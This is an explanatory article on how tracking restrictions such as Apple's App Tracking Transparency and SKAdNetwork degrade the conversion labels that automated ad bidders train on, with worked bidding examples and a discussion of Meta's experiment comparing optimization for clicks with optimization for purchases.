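# How Tracking Restrictions Degrade the Feedback That Automated Ad Systems Learn From

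## How automated ad systems learn from sales, and what privacy rules took away

Automated ad systems are programs that choose which ad to show each person and how much to bid to show it. Platforms such as Google and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, typically sell ad space one view at a time, in auctions that finish before the page or feed has loaded. No person could bid that fast, so advertisers instead specify what result they want and roughly what they would pay for it. The result, called a conversion, might be a purchase, a sign-up or an app installation. Software called an automated bidder predicts how likely each person is to convert and bids more for people who are more likely to.

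These systems learn from records of who converted after seeing which ad. The records used to be detailed because cookies in web browsers and device identifiers on phones let platforms connect an ad in one place to a purchase in another. Privacy laws, browser changes and, from April 2021, a consent prompt on Apple's phones have removed many of those connections and delayed others or made them less precise. The industry calls this signal loss. Automated bidding continued with the remaining records, making online advertising a very large case of software optimizing toward feedback that is partly wrong.

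### The learning loop

Suppose a shoe shop advertises on Instagram. When someone opens the app and an ad slot comes up, the platform collects the ads whose chosen audience includes that person. For each ad, a model estimates the chance that the person will take the action the advertiser wants. According to Instagram's help pages, the platform combines this estimate with the advertiser's bid and a score for the ad's quality. The ad with the highest total wins, even if another advertiser bid more.

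Most people who see the winning ad do nothing, but occasionally someone taps it, goes to the shop's website and buys a pair of shoes, perhaps a week later. The website sends a record of the purchase to the platform, which looks for an ad click to credit with it, a step known as attribution. The model trains on clicks labeled with their recorded outcomes, 1 for a conversion and 0 for none. The platform retrains the model on the new labels and uses the revised predictions in the next auctions. *TWICE* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) describes an ad system at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, that does this every hour. Meta uses the term "offsite conversion optimization" for the version that learns from purchases on outside websites. *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2024) explains that the platform collects data on these purchases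 in real time, predicts who else will buy, and steers the advertiser's budget toward those people.

The feedback loop has weaknesses even when tracking works. Conversions are rare compared with clicks, so the model has few positive examples to learn from. Developers also tend to train the model only on ads that somebody clicked, although it must then make predictions for everyone. *MTL-MHOL* (Tejera Vicente, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) identifies this mismatch as a source of bias. The bids also affect which data come back, because an ad that loses its auction gets no view, click or label.

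### From prediction to bid

The simplest rule for turning a prediction into a bid is a multiplication:

bid per click = target cost per conversion × predicted conversion rate

The conversion rate is the share of clicks that end in a conversion. *Optimized Cost Per Click in Online Advertising* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2024) gives an example in which an advertiser bids $10 for a conversion and the platform predicts a rate of 0.1, so a click is worth up to $1. At that price, ten clicks cost $10 and should bring one sale. To value a single view of the ad, the bidder also multiplies by the predicted chance of a click. With a 30% chance of a click, a 20% conversion rate and a bid of $100 per conversion, a view is worth $6.

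Badanidiyuru (2026), in *Model Monotonicity in Autobidding Auctions*, gives a short proof that the rule is optimal in a simple setting. The auction is first-price, so the winner pays its own bid. The advertiser wants as many conversions as possible at an average cost no higher than a target t, and has no budget limit. The bidder offers μ × t × p, where p is the predicted chance of a conversion and μ is a multiplier applied to every bid. Its wins then cost μ × t per conversion. A multiplier above 1 breaks the target, and one below 1 loses auctions the advertiser could have afforded, so the best choice is μ = 1, a bid of t × p.

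The formula differs in other auctions, but the bid still depends on predictions. In a second-price auction, the winner pays only the runner-up's bid, so its cost can fall below the target. *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2025) therefore treats the basic rule as a minimum bid. *Uncertainty Quantification of Click and Conversion Estimates for the Autobidding* (Zhigalskii, Pudovikov and colleagues, 2026) starts from a second-price auction with a fixed budget and a ceiling on the average cost of a click. The best bid there is still a linear function of the predicted click and conversion rates, so errors in the predictions directly affect the bids. Under the basic rule, a prediction that is 30% too low produces a bid that is 30% too low.

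### What the advertiser still decides

Google's *About Target CPA bidding* describes a fairly typical arrangement (CPA means cost per action). The advertiser sets a target for the average cost per conversion and chooses which kinds of conversion count. Google's software sets each bid using the campaign's history and current details such as device, browser, location and time of day. Some conversions cost more than the target and some less, because the software aims to meet it on average. Advertisers can set upper and lower bid limits in some campaigns, but Google advises against it because limits restrict the automation.

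Meta's Advantage+ takes over more of the advertiser's decisions. According to *Explaining Advantage+* (Rijo, 2026), a guide in the trade publication PPC Land, the advertiser supplies an objective, a budget, a country and the material for the ads, and Meta's software decides who sees which version, where, and at what price. Under the rules in Meta's *Advantage+ Campaign Experience for Sales, App, and Leads*, a campaign has Advantage+ status only if its budget covers the whole campaign, its audience settings are loose enough and it excludes no placements. Meta treats most of the advertiser's audience settings as suggestions, and in practice only location and minimum age are hard limits. Rijo traces the product to Apple's 2021 change, after which filling in the missing links took more data than any single advertiser had.

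The advertiser still chooses the optimization goal. Meta's *Bidding overview* explains that this goal determines who gets the ad, so an ad optimized for app installs goes to people who are more likely to install the app. For many campaigns, the advertiser could choose link clicks instead. But an advertiser who has let the system set audience, placement and price has few other ways to correct a bidder that learned from bad labels.

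### How a sale gets linked to an ad

The ad appears on one company's app and the sale happens on another company's site, so each company has a record of only one of the two events. Someone has to match these records before the ad system has a label to learn from.

On the web, ad systems did this largely with cookies. A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser to recognize that browser later. A third-party cookie belongs to a company other than the one whose site the person is visiting. If the shoe shop's pages load code from Meta, Meta can read its own cookie there and recognize the browser. That code, called the pixel, is a few lines of JavaScript or an image one pixel square. Wernerfelt and colleagues explain that it notifies Meta when a visitor buys something. They cite a 2021 survey in which 83% of US marketing professionals reported using third-party cookies.

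In phone apps, shops used a software development kit, a package of ready-made code, to do the pixel's job. To link activity across apps, the phone's operating system made the same number, called an advertising identifier, available to every app. The app that showed the ad and the app that made the sale each sent this number to a tracking service, which matched the two events. *Challenges and approaches to privacy preserving post-click conversion prediction* (O'Brien, Thiagarajan and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the standard arrangement before Apple's change. Another method, link decoration, adds an identifying code to the web address behind the ad.

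Even when a sale is matched perfectly to the ad clicks that preceded it, some rule has to assign the credit. If a buyer clicked on four ads before the purchase, the rule might give all the credit to the last click, all of it to the first, or an equal share to each. Labels therefore depended partly on convention even before the privacy restrictions. Applebaum, Busa-Fekete and colleagues (2026) note in *Statistical Learning from Attribution Sets* that such rules of thumb govern how labels are produced, and through them the bids.

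Privacy measures made it harder to match ad clicks with the purchases that followed. Apple's Safari and Mozilla's Firefox restricted third-party cookies, Apple required apps to ask permission before reading the phone's identifier, and laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation limit what companies may do with personal data. People still click and buy, and each company can still see what happens on its own sites and apps.

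### What can go wrong with a label

When a buyer has refused tracking, the purchase may never reach the platform, and the click can end up in the training data labeled 0, just like a click from someone who bought nothing. To measure the effect of missing labels, O'Brien and colleagues at Twitter took tens of millions of records with every label intact and deleted the labels of iPhone users, who made up 40–55% of the sample. A model trained only on Android users kept less than half of the original predictive performance. Adding back the iPhone users who had not updated their software did not help much, apparently because their buying patterns differed from those of the users whose labels were deleted.

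Other labels come late, and did so long before any privacy rule. A click from yesterday without a purchase may belong to someone who will buy next week. A platform that trains on it today teaches the model a false 0, and a platform that waits trains on a market that has since moved on. Li and colleagues put the difficulty in one line:

p_o(x) = p_v(x) × F(o | x)

Here p_v(x) is the chance that a person with characteristics x converts within the whole period that counts, say 30 days. F(o | x) is the fraction of those eventual buyers who have bought by the time the platform looks, say after one day. Fresh data shows only their product, p_o(x), so the platform cannot tell from that data alone whether a low figure means few buyers or slow ones. Kuaishou learned the timing separately, using purchases as they arrived, and this raised conversions by about 2% in a live test. Privacy systems make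 the problem worse by adding a random delay, typically 24 to 48 hours in those that O'Brien and colleagues reviewed.

Those systems also make labels coarse on purpose. The platform gets a count of sales for a group of clicks, without learning which click led to each sale. Each group's tag holds only about five bits, enough to tell 32 groups apart. Applebaum and colleagues study a related form of coarseness, in which each sale comes with a set of candidate clicks, only one of which is the real source. They prove that a model can still learn from such sets without bias if its developers know how likely each position in the set is to hold the true click. However, the model needs more data, ten times as much under their formula when there are ten equally likely candidates.

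A privacy system may then add random noise to the counts, or withhold the count for any group with very few clicks. The two affect a bidder differently. Noise can push a count up or down, whereas withholding only removes sales from the data, and only those from small groups.

A platform can replace missing labels with estimates. O'Brien and colleagues trained a small model on the users whose purchases they could see, using signals available only after the ad appeared, such as where on the ad the person tapped. They then labelled each remaining click with the model's estimated probability of a sale. With all iPhone labels deleted, the main model kept more than 94% of its performance. This was a simulation in which the users who agreed to tracking were chosen at random. Real users decide for themselves whether to agree, so O'Brien and colleagues expected to need the group counts to correct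 the estimates. Platforms now use the same idea when they credit modeled conversions to ads.

The last resort is to train on a proxy objective instead of sales, using something measurable that stands in for what the advertiser wants. This is usually clicks, because the platform can record them on its own pages. Click labels are complete and immediate, but they don't show whether the ad led to a sale.

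### Two phones

The harm a defect does depends largely on whether its errors cancel out. Random errors average out to zero over many observations, but systematic errors skew the data for a given group in the same direction, so more data does not remove them.

In a hypothetical example, an advertiser has a target of $40 per sale and shows ads on two types of phone, A and B. On both, 2% of clicks end in a sale, so the right bid is $40 × 0.02, or $0.80 a click.

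Even when every sale is recorded, chance causes random error. Ten thousand clicks should bring 200 sales, but the count will typically be off by about 14 in either direction. That puts the estimated rate between about 1.86% and 2.14%, and the bid between 74 and 86 cents. After a million clicks, the typical error in the bid is about half a cent. Noise that a privacy system adds on purpose also averages out if it centres on zero, but this takes more clicks.

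Suppose the platform can't see half the sales on phone A because half of its buyers have refused tracking. Zhang and colleagues show that if only a share α of conversions reaches the platform, the predicted rate becomes α times the true rate. (They were considering advertisers who hide sales from the platform, and found that an advertiser paying by the click has good reason not to.) With α at one half, the predicted rate on phone A is 1% and the bid falls to $0.40. Another million clicks would only reduce the uncertainty around the 1% estimate.

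At that price the advertiser loses every auction on phone A in which a rival offers between 40 and 80 cents, even though all of those auctions were worth winning. The unspent money goes to phone B, where clicks cost more and the people clicking are no more likely to buy. Worse, the advertiser can't see the problem in its report. In a first-price auction, a hundred clicks on phone A cost $40 and bring two sales, but the platform sees only one. It therefore records a cost per sale of $40, which matches both the target and the figure for phone B, when the true cost on phone A is $20.

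If half the sales go unseen on both phones, both bids fall to $0.40. The advertiser wins too few auctions, but the two bids are still correct relative to each other, so the error is easy to fix. A shop whose till records twice as many sales from its ads as the platform reports can double its target to $80, which returns both bids to $0.80. If only phone A's sales are undercounted, doubling the target corrects the bid on phone A but raises the bid on phone B too high, so each sale there costs $80.

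| Sales unseen | Target | Bid on phone A | Bid on phone B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40 | $0.80 | $0.80 |
| Half on A only | $40 | $0.40 | $0.80 |
| Half on A only | $80 | $0.80 | $1.60 |
| Half on both | $40 | $0.40 | $0.40 |
| Half on both | $80 | $0.80 | $0.80 |

Actual signal loss is probably uneven. Apple's prompt affects only Apple's devices, and each browser has its own rules. O'Brien and colleagues also warn that people who accept tracking probably behave differently from people who refuse it, and that users may be warier of tracking for some kinds of purchase than for others.

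### What full tracking never recorded

Restoring every missing record would bring back the 80-cent bids, but it would not show that 80 cents was the right price. An advertiser wants incremental conversions, the ones that would not have happened without the ad. A conversion record shows that a person clicked and then bought, but not whether they would have bought anyway. In *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers*, an earlier presentation of their research at Meta, Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2023) warn that the sales found by purchase optimization in general may not be incremental.

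Bids based on the chance of a sale can differ widely from bids based on the sales an ad adds. For example, a regular customer of the shoe shop might have a 10% chance of buying after clicking on the ad and a 9% chance without it, while a newcomer has a 3% chance with the ad and 0.5% without. At a target of $40, the basic rule bids $4.00 for the regular's click and $1.20 for the newcomer's. The ad raises the regular's chance of buying by 1 percentage point and the newcomer's by 2.5, so bids for incremental sales would be $0.40 and $1.00. Even with error-free labels, the basic rule bids ten times too much for the regular and wrongly ranks the regular above the newcomer.

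Randomized experiments can close part of this gap by withholding the ad from a randomly chosen group, known as a holdout, and comparing how much each group buys. But this comparison gives only a group average, and the bidder trains on a label for each click.

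## Apple's tracking prompt and the reports that replaced tracking

On April 26, 2021, Apple released iOS 14.5, which stopped iPhone apps from reading the phone's advertising identifier without the owner's permission. Apple calls this policy App Tracking Transparency, or ATT. Before it, an app could read the identifier unless the owner had turned tracking off in the phone's settings. When people refuse permission, advertisers have to rely on SKAdNetwork, an Apple system in which the phone reports that an ad led to an install and adds a small number describing what the new user did. Apple later built a successor, AdAttributionKit.

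### What people agree to or refuse

An app that wants the identifier must show a standard box asking for permission to "track your activity across other companies' apps and websites." The original buttons read "Ask App Not to Track" and "Allow," and the developer can add a sentence or two of explanation. Kraft, Skiera and Koschella (2023), in *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage*, explain that under Apple's original rules, developers could not ask again after a user refused, and could not ask minors or anyone who had switched off such requests for the whole phone. Developers could choose when to ask, for example just after a player reached a new level in a game.

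After a person refuses tracking, the identifier contains only zeros. Apple's rules also forbid the developer from linking its data about that person with other companies' data for targeted advertising or ad measurement. The developer keeps a second identifier, but it works only across the developer's own apps, so it can't match a sale to an ad in another company's app. *Show me the Money* (Ayala-Gómez, Horppu and colleagues, 2021) points out that a match requires consent in both the app that showed the ad and the app it promoted.

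### How many people refuse

The most familiar statistic about ATT, that it cut the share of trackable iPhone users in the United States from 72.6% to 17.9%, comes from a paper by Kraft and colleagues, which rounds the figures to 73% and 18%. *Explaining App Tracking Transparency* (Rijo, 2026) still used the statistic in October 2026, and 9to5Mac credits it to researchers in Frankfurt. The percentages are shares of ad slots on Apple devices, so a person who spends all day in apps counts for more than one who rarely opens them. The data came from a company that buys mobile ads for advertisers and sees about 30 billion ad slots a day. The first figure covers most of April 2021, and the second covers October 2021 to March 2022. Android phones, which had no such prompt, stayed at about 94% throughout.

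Kraft and colleagues also show where the consent went. On March 31, 2022, adults accounted for 93% of the US slots. Of those, 54% came from phones whose owners still allowed apps to ask. Apps had asked in 93% of the remaining cases, and 36% of the people they asked had agreed:

0.93 × 0.54 × 0.93 × 0.36 ≈ 0.17

Published opt-in rates vary partly because companies count different groups. On the same day, a company could truthfully report that 36% of people opted in or that 17% of traffic was trackable. Adjust, a firm that measures app advertising, found an opt-in rate of 16% in May 2021 and 25% a year later, according to PhoneArena's *New report says increasing number of iOS users seeing the value*. Its average rose from 35% in the first quarter of 2025 to 38% in the first quarter of 2026, according to PPC Land's *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026). AppsFlyer,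 a competitor, put the rate at 50% in April 2025, according to Knowles's *Marketers embrace privacy, with 50% of users opting into tracking* (2025).

Consent has grown since 2021, but an opt-in rate of 38% gives a platform less than 38% of its labels, because a person must agree in both the app with the ad and the app with the sale. If people decided independently in each app, only about 14% (0.38 × 0.38) would agree in both. Someone who agrees once is presumably more likely to agree again, so the real share is probably between 14% and 38%.

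### Who says yes

The people who agree to tracking are not a random sample. Kraft and colleagues compared countries and days and found that where more people had left tracking requests switched on, a smaller share of those asked said yes (the correlation was −0.33). Perhaps the most privacy-minded people turn requests off, which leaves a more willing group to be asked, or perhaps people turn them off after getting tired of refusing one app after another. Either way, few of the people who still produce complete labels care strongly about privacy.

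The prompt's wording also affects who agrees. In *ATT vs. Personalized Ads* (2024), Baviskar, Chowdhury and colleagues surveyed 11,000 iPhone users in the US and UK, randomly showing each person either the tracking prompt or the friendlier prompt that Apple uses for personalized ads in its own apps. Only 13% said they would accept the tracking prompt, compared with 25% for Apple's own. The gap was about 15 percentage points among people who said they liked personalized ads. The tracking prompt also made people 9 points more likely to think that agreeing would reveal their location. These were survey answers with nothing at stake, and two of the researchers work for Meta, which would gain from a gentler prompt. Still, because the prompts were assigned at random, it is hard to explain the gap by anything else. Some people apparently refuse because of how Apple asks, including people who would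 like the ads that tracking makes possible.

This matters to a model trained only on people who agreed. Let c be the share who agree, and let p_yes and p_no be the conversion rates of those who agree and those who refuse. The conversion rate for everyone is

p = c × p_yes + (1 − c) × p_no

The model learns p_yes, so its error for the whole population is (1 − c) × (p_yes − p_no). Suppose 38% of people agree to tracking, and 3% of their clicks lead to a sale, compared with 2% for people who refuse. The overall rate is 2.38%, but the model predicts 3%. With a target of $40 per sale, it bids $1.20 for a click from someone who refused, when the right bid is $0.80, so each sale to these people costs $60.

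In the earlier example of the two phones, the platform labeled unseen sales as zeros and bid too little. Here its training data excludes people who refused tracking, and it bids too much. If those people were more likely to buy than those who consented, it would bid too little again. The platform can't determine which group is more likely to buy from the records of consenting users alone.

A platform can correct for differences it can see. If users who consent to tracking are younger than average and the platform knows everyone's age, it can give young consenting users less weight in training. That doesn't help if people of the same age, in the same country and with the same phone, buy at different rates depending on whether they consented.

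Bidders seem to value the identifier highly. Kraft and colleagues found that in February 2022, US ad slots with the identifier cost 51% more than slots in the same app without it. Some of that premium probably reflects better targeting, and some may reflect differences between users whose identifier is available and those whose identifier isn't. The comparison can't separate the two.

### What the phone sends instead

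Under SKAdNetwork, the phone's operating system matches ads to installs. When someone taps an ad for a game, installs the game and opens it, the operating system later sends a report, called a postback, to the advertising network that placed the ad. The postback identifies the network and the campaign but not the person.

The report can also include a conversion value, a six-bit number from 0 to 63 whose meaning the developer chooses. Ayala-Gómez and colleagues, who studied version 2 of the system, describe one common scheme in which each bit records whether the player has done a particular thing, such as finishing the tutorial. Another scheme sorts players into bands by how much they have spent. The app sets the value without knowing which ad, if any, brought the player.

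In version 2, opening the app for the first time started a 24-hour timer. The app could raise the code during that time, and each increase restarted the timer. When the timer ran out, the phone waited a further random period of up to 24 hours before sending the postback. This delay made it harder to match the postback to a particular installation by its arrival time. A developer could in theory keep the timer running for two months by raising the code one step a day. In practice, the limit was about a week, and many ad networks recommended a single day because they wanted the data sooner.

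The phone also left out the code if too few people were in the same group, because a code shared by only three players, for example, could help identify them. The network then received a blank, which Apple calls a null value. Apple did not disclose the minimum group size, or whether it counted people by campaign, by country or in some other way.

Version 4, which Apple released in October 2022, added longer observation periods and a coarse value that can only be low, medium or high. The phone can now send up to three postbacks for one installation.

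| Days after first opening | What the postback can report | Random delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | A code from 0 to 63, a coarse value, or neither | 24–48 hours |
| 3–7 | A coarse value | 24–144 hours |
| 8–35 | A coarse value | 24–144 hours |

How much the network receives depends on what Apple calls crowd anonymity. Apple sorts installations into four tiers by crowd size, but its documentation doesn't give the cutoffs. In the lowest tier, the network gets a single postback with no conversion value. The second tier allows coarse values. The top two tiers allow the full code in the first postback, and only the highest also allows the name of the app where the ad ran. A network can label each ad with four digits, enough to distinguish 10,000 combinations of campaign, design and placement, but for a small crowd it gets back only two of them, enough to distinguish 100.

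AdAttributionKit, which arrived in March 2024 with iOS 17.4, kept the codes, reporting periods and crowd tiers. It extended the system to apps from other companies' app stores, which European law required Apple to allow, and later to ads that bring existing users back to an app. In 2025, Apple let developers set how long after an ad an installation could still be credited to it, and added the user's country to postbacks when the crowd was large enough. A bidder can use the country to divide its data more finely, but still gets no labels for individual clicks.

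### A month of spending in 64 codes

A hypothetical puzzle game is free to install and sells extra lives. Its developer wants players who will spend money over their first 30 days, but must set each player's detailed code after two days. The developer gives code 0 to players who have spent nothing by then and divides the rest into 63 bands. The table shows three of the codes and two campaigns whose players all received one of those three.

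| Code | Spending in first two days | Average 30-day spending | Players from campaign L | Players from campaign S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | $0.50 | 9,600 | 38 |
| 10 | About $3 | $12 | 350 | 1 |
| 40 | About $25 | $90 | 50 | 1 |

The developer calculates the 30-day averages from its own records, which show every player's code and spending but not the ad that brought the player. The postbacks supply the missing half: they show how many players with each code came from each campaign. For campaign L, multiplying the counts by the averages gives

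9,600 × $0.50 + 350 × $12 + 50 × $90 = $13,500

That is $1.35 per installation, so the developer can afford up to $1.35 for another one like it. This estimate is based on all the players, including those who refused tracking, and reaches the bidder within a few days of the installations.

But the calculation assumes that players with the same code spend the same amount on average in every campaign. Suppose campaign L attracts cautious people who spend nothing for a week and then start to pay, so that its code-0 players eventually spend an average of $1.00 each. The campaign is then worth $18,300, or $1.83 per installation, and the developer underbids by about a quarter. More installations wouldn't correct this because the first postback gives the cautious spenders the same code as people who will never pay.

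The postback for days 8–35 might reveal the error, since more of campaign L's players would show up as medium or high. But it arrives 36 to 41 days after a player first opens the app, and by then the bidder has spent more than a month buying at the wrong price. Prices and competing ads may also have changed.

Campaign S has a different problem. If its 40 postbacks arrived complete, the estimate would be $121, about $3 per player and more than twice the figure for campaign L. Most of that comes from one big spender, so a careful developer would want more data. But if the campaign falls into the lowest crowd tier, all 40 postbacks arrive without a code. They show that 40 people installed the game, but not what those people spent. If the bidder treats the blanks as zeros, it will stop buying. If it gives each blank the average value of an installation, it will treat campaign S like any other.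 The developer can avoid the blanks by spending more on the campaign before it knows whether the campaign is any good. It can also merge the campaign with others, but then it can't use the postbacks to tell them apart.

Even the complete reports for campaign L describe groups, while the bidder has to price one ad slot at a time. The reports show that 400 of the 10,000 players paid early, but not which of the people who saw the ad were among those 400. A model can learn to make individual predictions from group totals, but this requires special algorithms. It is simpler to use the reports to correct a model trained on consenting users. If that model predicted 600 early payers in campaign L and the postbacks show 400, the platform can cut all its predictions for the campaign by a third. This corrects the total but not any errors in how the model ranks people by their likelihood of paying.

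### A test on half a million players

Ayala-Gómez and colleagues ran an early test of how much developers can learn from these codes. Four of the five researchers worked on it at Rovio, the Finnish company that makes Angry Birds. They first proved that the calculation used above, the count for each code multiplied by the average spending for that code, minimizes the squared error in estimating a campaign's revenue if Apple withholds nothing and the developer has no other information about the campaigns.

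They then took six months of records from a free-to-play game, covering more than 500,000 players who came from 213 ad campaigns on seven networks. Conventional tracking had already linked these players to campaigns, so the researchers could hide the links, convert each player's behavior into a code, estimate each campaign's revenue from the codes alone and compare the estimate with the tracked revenue. Their benchmark was a scheme, impossible in practice, that sorted players by what they would actually spend over 30 days.

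With no codes withheld, a scheme based on six actions from the player's first day did 42% worse than the benchmark at attributing revenue to campaigns. A scheme based on about a day of spending did 32% worse, and one that followed spending for up to a week did 17% worse. Random codes did 62% worse. Players seldom buy anything on the first day, so a week of observation separated payers from non-payers much better. However, the weekly scheme needed three of the six bits to count the days, partly because the code had to keep rising to keep the timer from running out. That left only eight bands for spending. The scheme also worked only for players who kept coming back to the app.

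Withholding small groups removed much of this advantage. More than 95% of players in games like this never pay, so code 0 is always common enough to report, while the codes for payers are rare and tend to be left blank. With a threshold of 100 players, the three-day spending scheme overtook the weekly one. Since most of the blanks came from payers, a campaign with many blanks had probably brought in many payers. The researchers found that dividing the withheld revenue in proportion to each campaign's blanks gave much better estimates than dividing it equally.

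The ranking of the schemes is useful, but the researchers had to guess the thresholds because Apple keeps its own secret. The experiment also predates coarse values and the later reporting periods, and it measured how accurately a developer could judge whole campaigns after the fact, which is easier than bidding. Even so, the errors grew when the researchers extended the target from 30 days of spending to 60 and 90, because players who looked alike in their first days later behaved very differently.

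### Europe rewrites the prompt

European competition authorities have since forced Apple to change the question. In February 2025, Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt (2025), gave its preliminary view that Apple might be breaking the law by applying ATT's strict requirements to other companies' apps but not to its own. Apple doesn't combine data across companies for its own advertising, so it shows the friendlier prompt that Baviskar and colleagues tested instead of the tracking prompt. *App Tracking Transparency Changes in Germany* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the critic Nick Heer, who noticed that Apple had put the button for refusing at the top of the tracking prompt and at the bottom of the prompt for its own advertising.

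France fined Apple €150 million over ATT in March 2025, and Italy fined it €98.6 million that December. Germany's Bundeskartellamt settled with no fine and no finding that Apple had broken the law. It announced on August 17, 2026 that it had made a set of promises by Apple legally binding for seven years. Apple maintains that its rules were always legal. PPC Land lists the main changes. Apple will remove the word "tracking" and a warning symbol of a raised hand, and make the two prompts more alike in wording and button order. Developers will get up to 4,000 characters to explain why they want the data. They may also combine Apple's question with the consent request that data protection law requires, so that users answer only once.

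Apple then extended the new prompt beyond Germany. Rijo (2026), in *5 EU countries lose Apple's standard tracking prompt for a redesigned one*, describes a September 16 notice to developers under which the new prompt is the only version available in Germany, France, Italy, Poland and Romania and is optional in the rest of the European Union. Apple's sample text is a request for permission to "link your app activity with data from other companies' apps," and the buttons now read "Allow" and "Reject." Apple released the prompt with iOS 27.2 on October 26, 2026, and it appears in the release summary that Tsai (2026) quotes in *iOS 27.2 and iPadOS 27.2*.

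Across the EU, developers may also ask again for permission to track a year after a person's last answer. In Germany, they may show the new prompt once without waiting a year, even to people who refused the old one, according to the text of Apple's promises in *Apple's German ATT deal lets apps re-ask users who already said no* (Rijo, 2026). Neither permission covers people who have switched off tracking requests for the whole phone. Phones with requests switched off accounted for 46% of adult traffic in the US figures from March 2022, so repeat prompts may reach far fewer people than have refused tracking.

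It is too early to know whether more people will agree. Adjust's 38% figure dates from months before the change, and on November 13 Rijo still considered the effect on opt-in rates an open question. The survey by Baviskar and colleagues suggests wording could matter a good deal, although they tested Apple's own advertising prompt, not the new European one. Andreas Mundt, the Bundeskartellamt's president, said that raising consent rates was not the aim and that people should be able to refuse as freely as they agree.

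If consent rises, ad platforms will get more labels, and many of the new ones will come from people who refused under the old wording. A model trained on last year's consenting users has learned little about the people who refused. An apparent change in Germany's conversion rate this winter could reflect a change in how people shop, or only in whose purchases the platform can see.

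## Meta's experiment: optimizing for clicks instead of purchases

In the autumn of 2021, a few months after Apple introduced its prompt, Meta ran an experiment to find out how much advertisers gain from purchase records. For a small part of each campaign's audience, it targeted people likely to click on the ad instead of people likely to buy. Wernerfelt and colleagues reported in *Marketing Science* in 2025 that this raised the typical cost of gaining a customer by 31%, from $38.16 to $49.93. The experiment covered more than 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram.

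Apple's change simultaneously removed some of Meta's labels, some of its information about people and some of its ability to measure results. The experiment was designed to change only the label, an approach Wernerfelt and colleagues described in a 2023 presentation as "taking X's as fixed, varying Y's." The prediction model learned to predict clicks instead of purchases, but it could still use Meta's information about each person, including data derived from past purchases.

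### Two slices of every campaign

The researchers ran two versions of each campaign side by side, one optimized for purchases as usual and the other for clicks. Meta gave the purchase version a random 5% of the campaign's audience, along with 5% of its budget, and gave the click version a slice of the same size. Comparing advertisers who already optimize for clicks with those who optimize for purchases would prove little, because the first group may sell different products or make weaker ads.

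A tenth of the people in each slice formed a holdout. When the campaign won an auction to reach one of them, Meta showed the runner-up's ad instead. Each slice needed its own holdout because the two models pick different people, who might buy at different rates even without the campaign's ad.

The pixel went on recording purchases in both slices, so the researchers could judge the click-optimized ads by the customers they brought in. For each slice they calculated

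incremental customers per dollar = (B_ad − B_holdout × N_ad / N_holdout) / spending

Here B is the number of buyers and N the total number of people, each counted separately for the group sent the ad and the holdout. The group sent the ad is about nine times as large as the holdout, so each buyer in the holdout represents about nine people in the ad group who would have bought anyway.

Most advertising experiments cover only advertisers who chose to run one. Here, Meta showed a notice to advertisers who had recently optimized for purchases or other offsite actions. Of those who saw it, 94% did not opt out, and Meta included them all. These advertisers ran 187,922 campaigns during the week of the experiment. The main analysis uses the 70,909 that seemed likely to reach 50 conversions a week, the minimum that Meta recommends for purchase optimization. More than 60% of the campaigns fell short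 of that minimum.

### Correcting for chance

We can learn almost nothing from a single campaign. In the median purchase-optimized slice, Meta sent the ad to about 6,900 people, and seven of them bought something. The median holdout had about 770 people and no buyers. If one person in that holdout had bought, the formula would have counted nine sales that would have happened without the ad, and the campaign would have appeared to lose two customers. In the raw results, more than a quarter of campaigns seemed to drive customers away.

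Some of the records were also wrong. *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers on Meta* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2022), a preliminary draft, mentions advertisers who had set up their pixels to report every page view as a purchase because they mistakenly believed Meta would favor them for it. In the most extreme case, a campaign apparently gained more than 5,000 customers per dollar.

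To estimate the spread of the campaigns' true effects, the researchers used deconvolution, a statistical method. The raw estimates vary partly because the true effects differ and partly because of luck. The number of people and buyers in each campaign shows roughly how much luck to expect. Deconvolution finds the spread of true effects that, with that much luck added, would be most likely to produce the raw estimates. It can't show whether a particular campaign worked, but it can estimate how many campaigns worked and how well.

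The researchers assumed that luck follows a bell curve, which is doubtful for a campaign with seven buyers. However, the results changed little when they kept only campaigns with more than 50 buyers in the experiment. Correcting for luck reduced the estimated share of campaigns that lost customers to about 4.5%. It also lowered the estimated cost increase to 31%, from 55% based on the raw medians.

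### What the switch cost

With purchase optimization, the median campaign gained 26.2 incremental customers for every $1,000 it spent. The median loss from switching to clicks was 6.2, which leaves 20. At the median weekly budget of $1,259, an advertiser would gain 25 customers a week instead of 33. The dollar figures in the table come from the same subtraction, so the 31% increase combines two medians and is not the increase for a typical campaign.

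| Campaigns | Cost per incremental customer, optimizing for purchases | Optimizing for clicks | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sample | $38.16 | $49.93 | 31% |
| Advertisers with below-median spending | $12.37 | $15.82 | 28% |
| Advertisers with above-median spending | $74.06 | $103.03 | 39% |
| Wider sample, including campaigns below Meta's minimum | $74.13 | $92.23 | 24% |
| Main sample, buyers six months later | $112.69 | $154.77 | 37% |

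The cost of a new customer varied widely between campaigns to begin with, from $5.86 at the 10th percentile to $241.95 at the 90th. The harm from switching was more uniform. Half of all campaigns lost between 2.6 and 9.9 customers per $1,000 spent, and about 90% lost at least some.

Wernerfelt and colleagues write in their published abstract that losing offsite data "disproportionately hurts small scale advertisers." Advertisers who had spent less than the median over the previous eight weeks lost 17.6 customers per $1,000, compared with 3.8 for the rest. But the small advertisers' ads had been about six times as effective, so their loss was smaller in percentage terms. The researchers acknowledge this in a footnote and prefer the absolute comparison, because a percentage also depends on how effective the ads were at the start. In the 2022 draft, which used Meta's own classification of small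 and large businesses, the percentage was higher for small advertisers (37%) than for large ones (19%). The claim therefore seems safe for customers lost per dollar, but not for the proportional rise in costs.

In the wider sample, which adds campaigns with too few sales to meet Meta's minimum, switching to clicks raised costs by only 24%. A model trained on only a few purchases probably can't predict them well, so an advertiser loses less by no longer optimizing for them.

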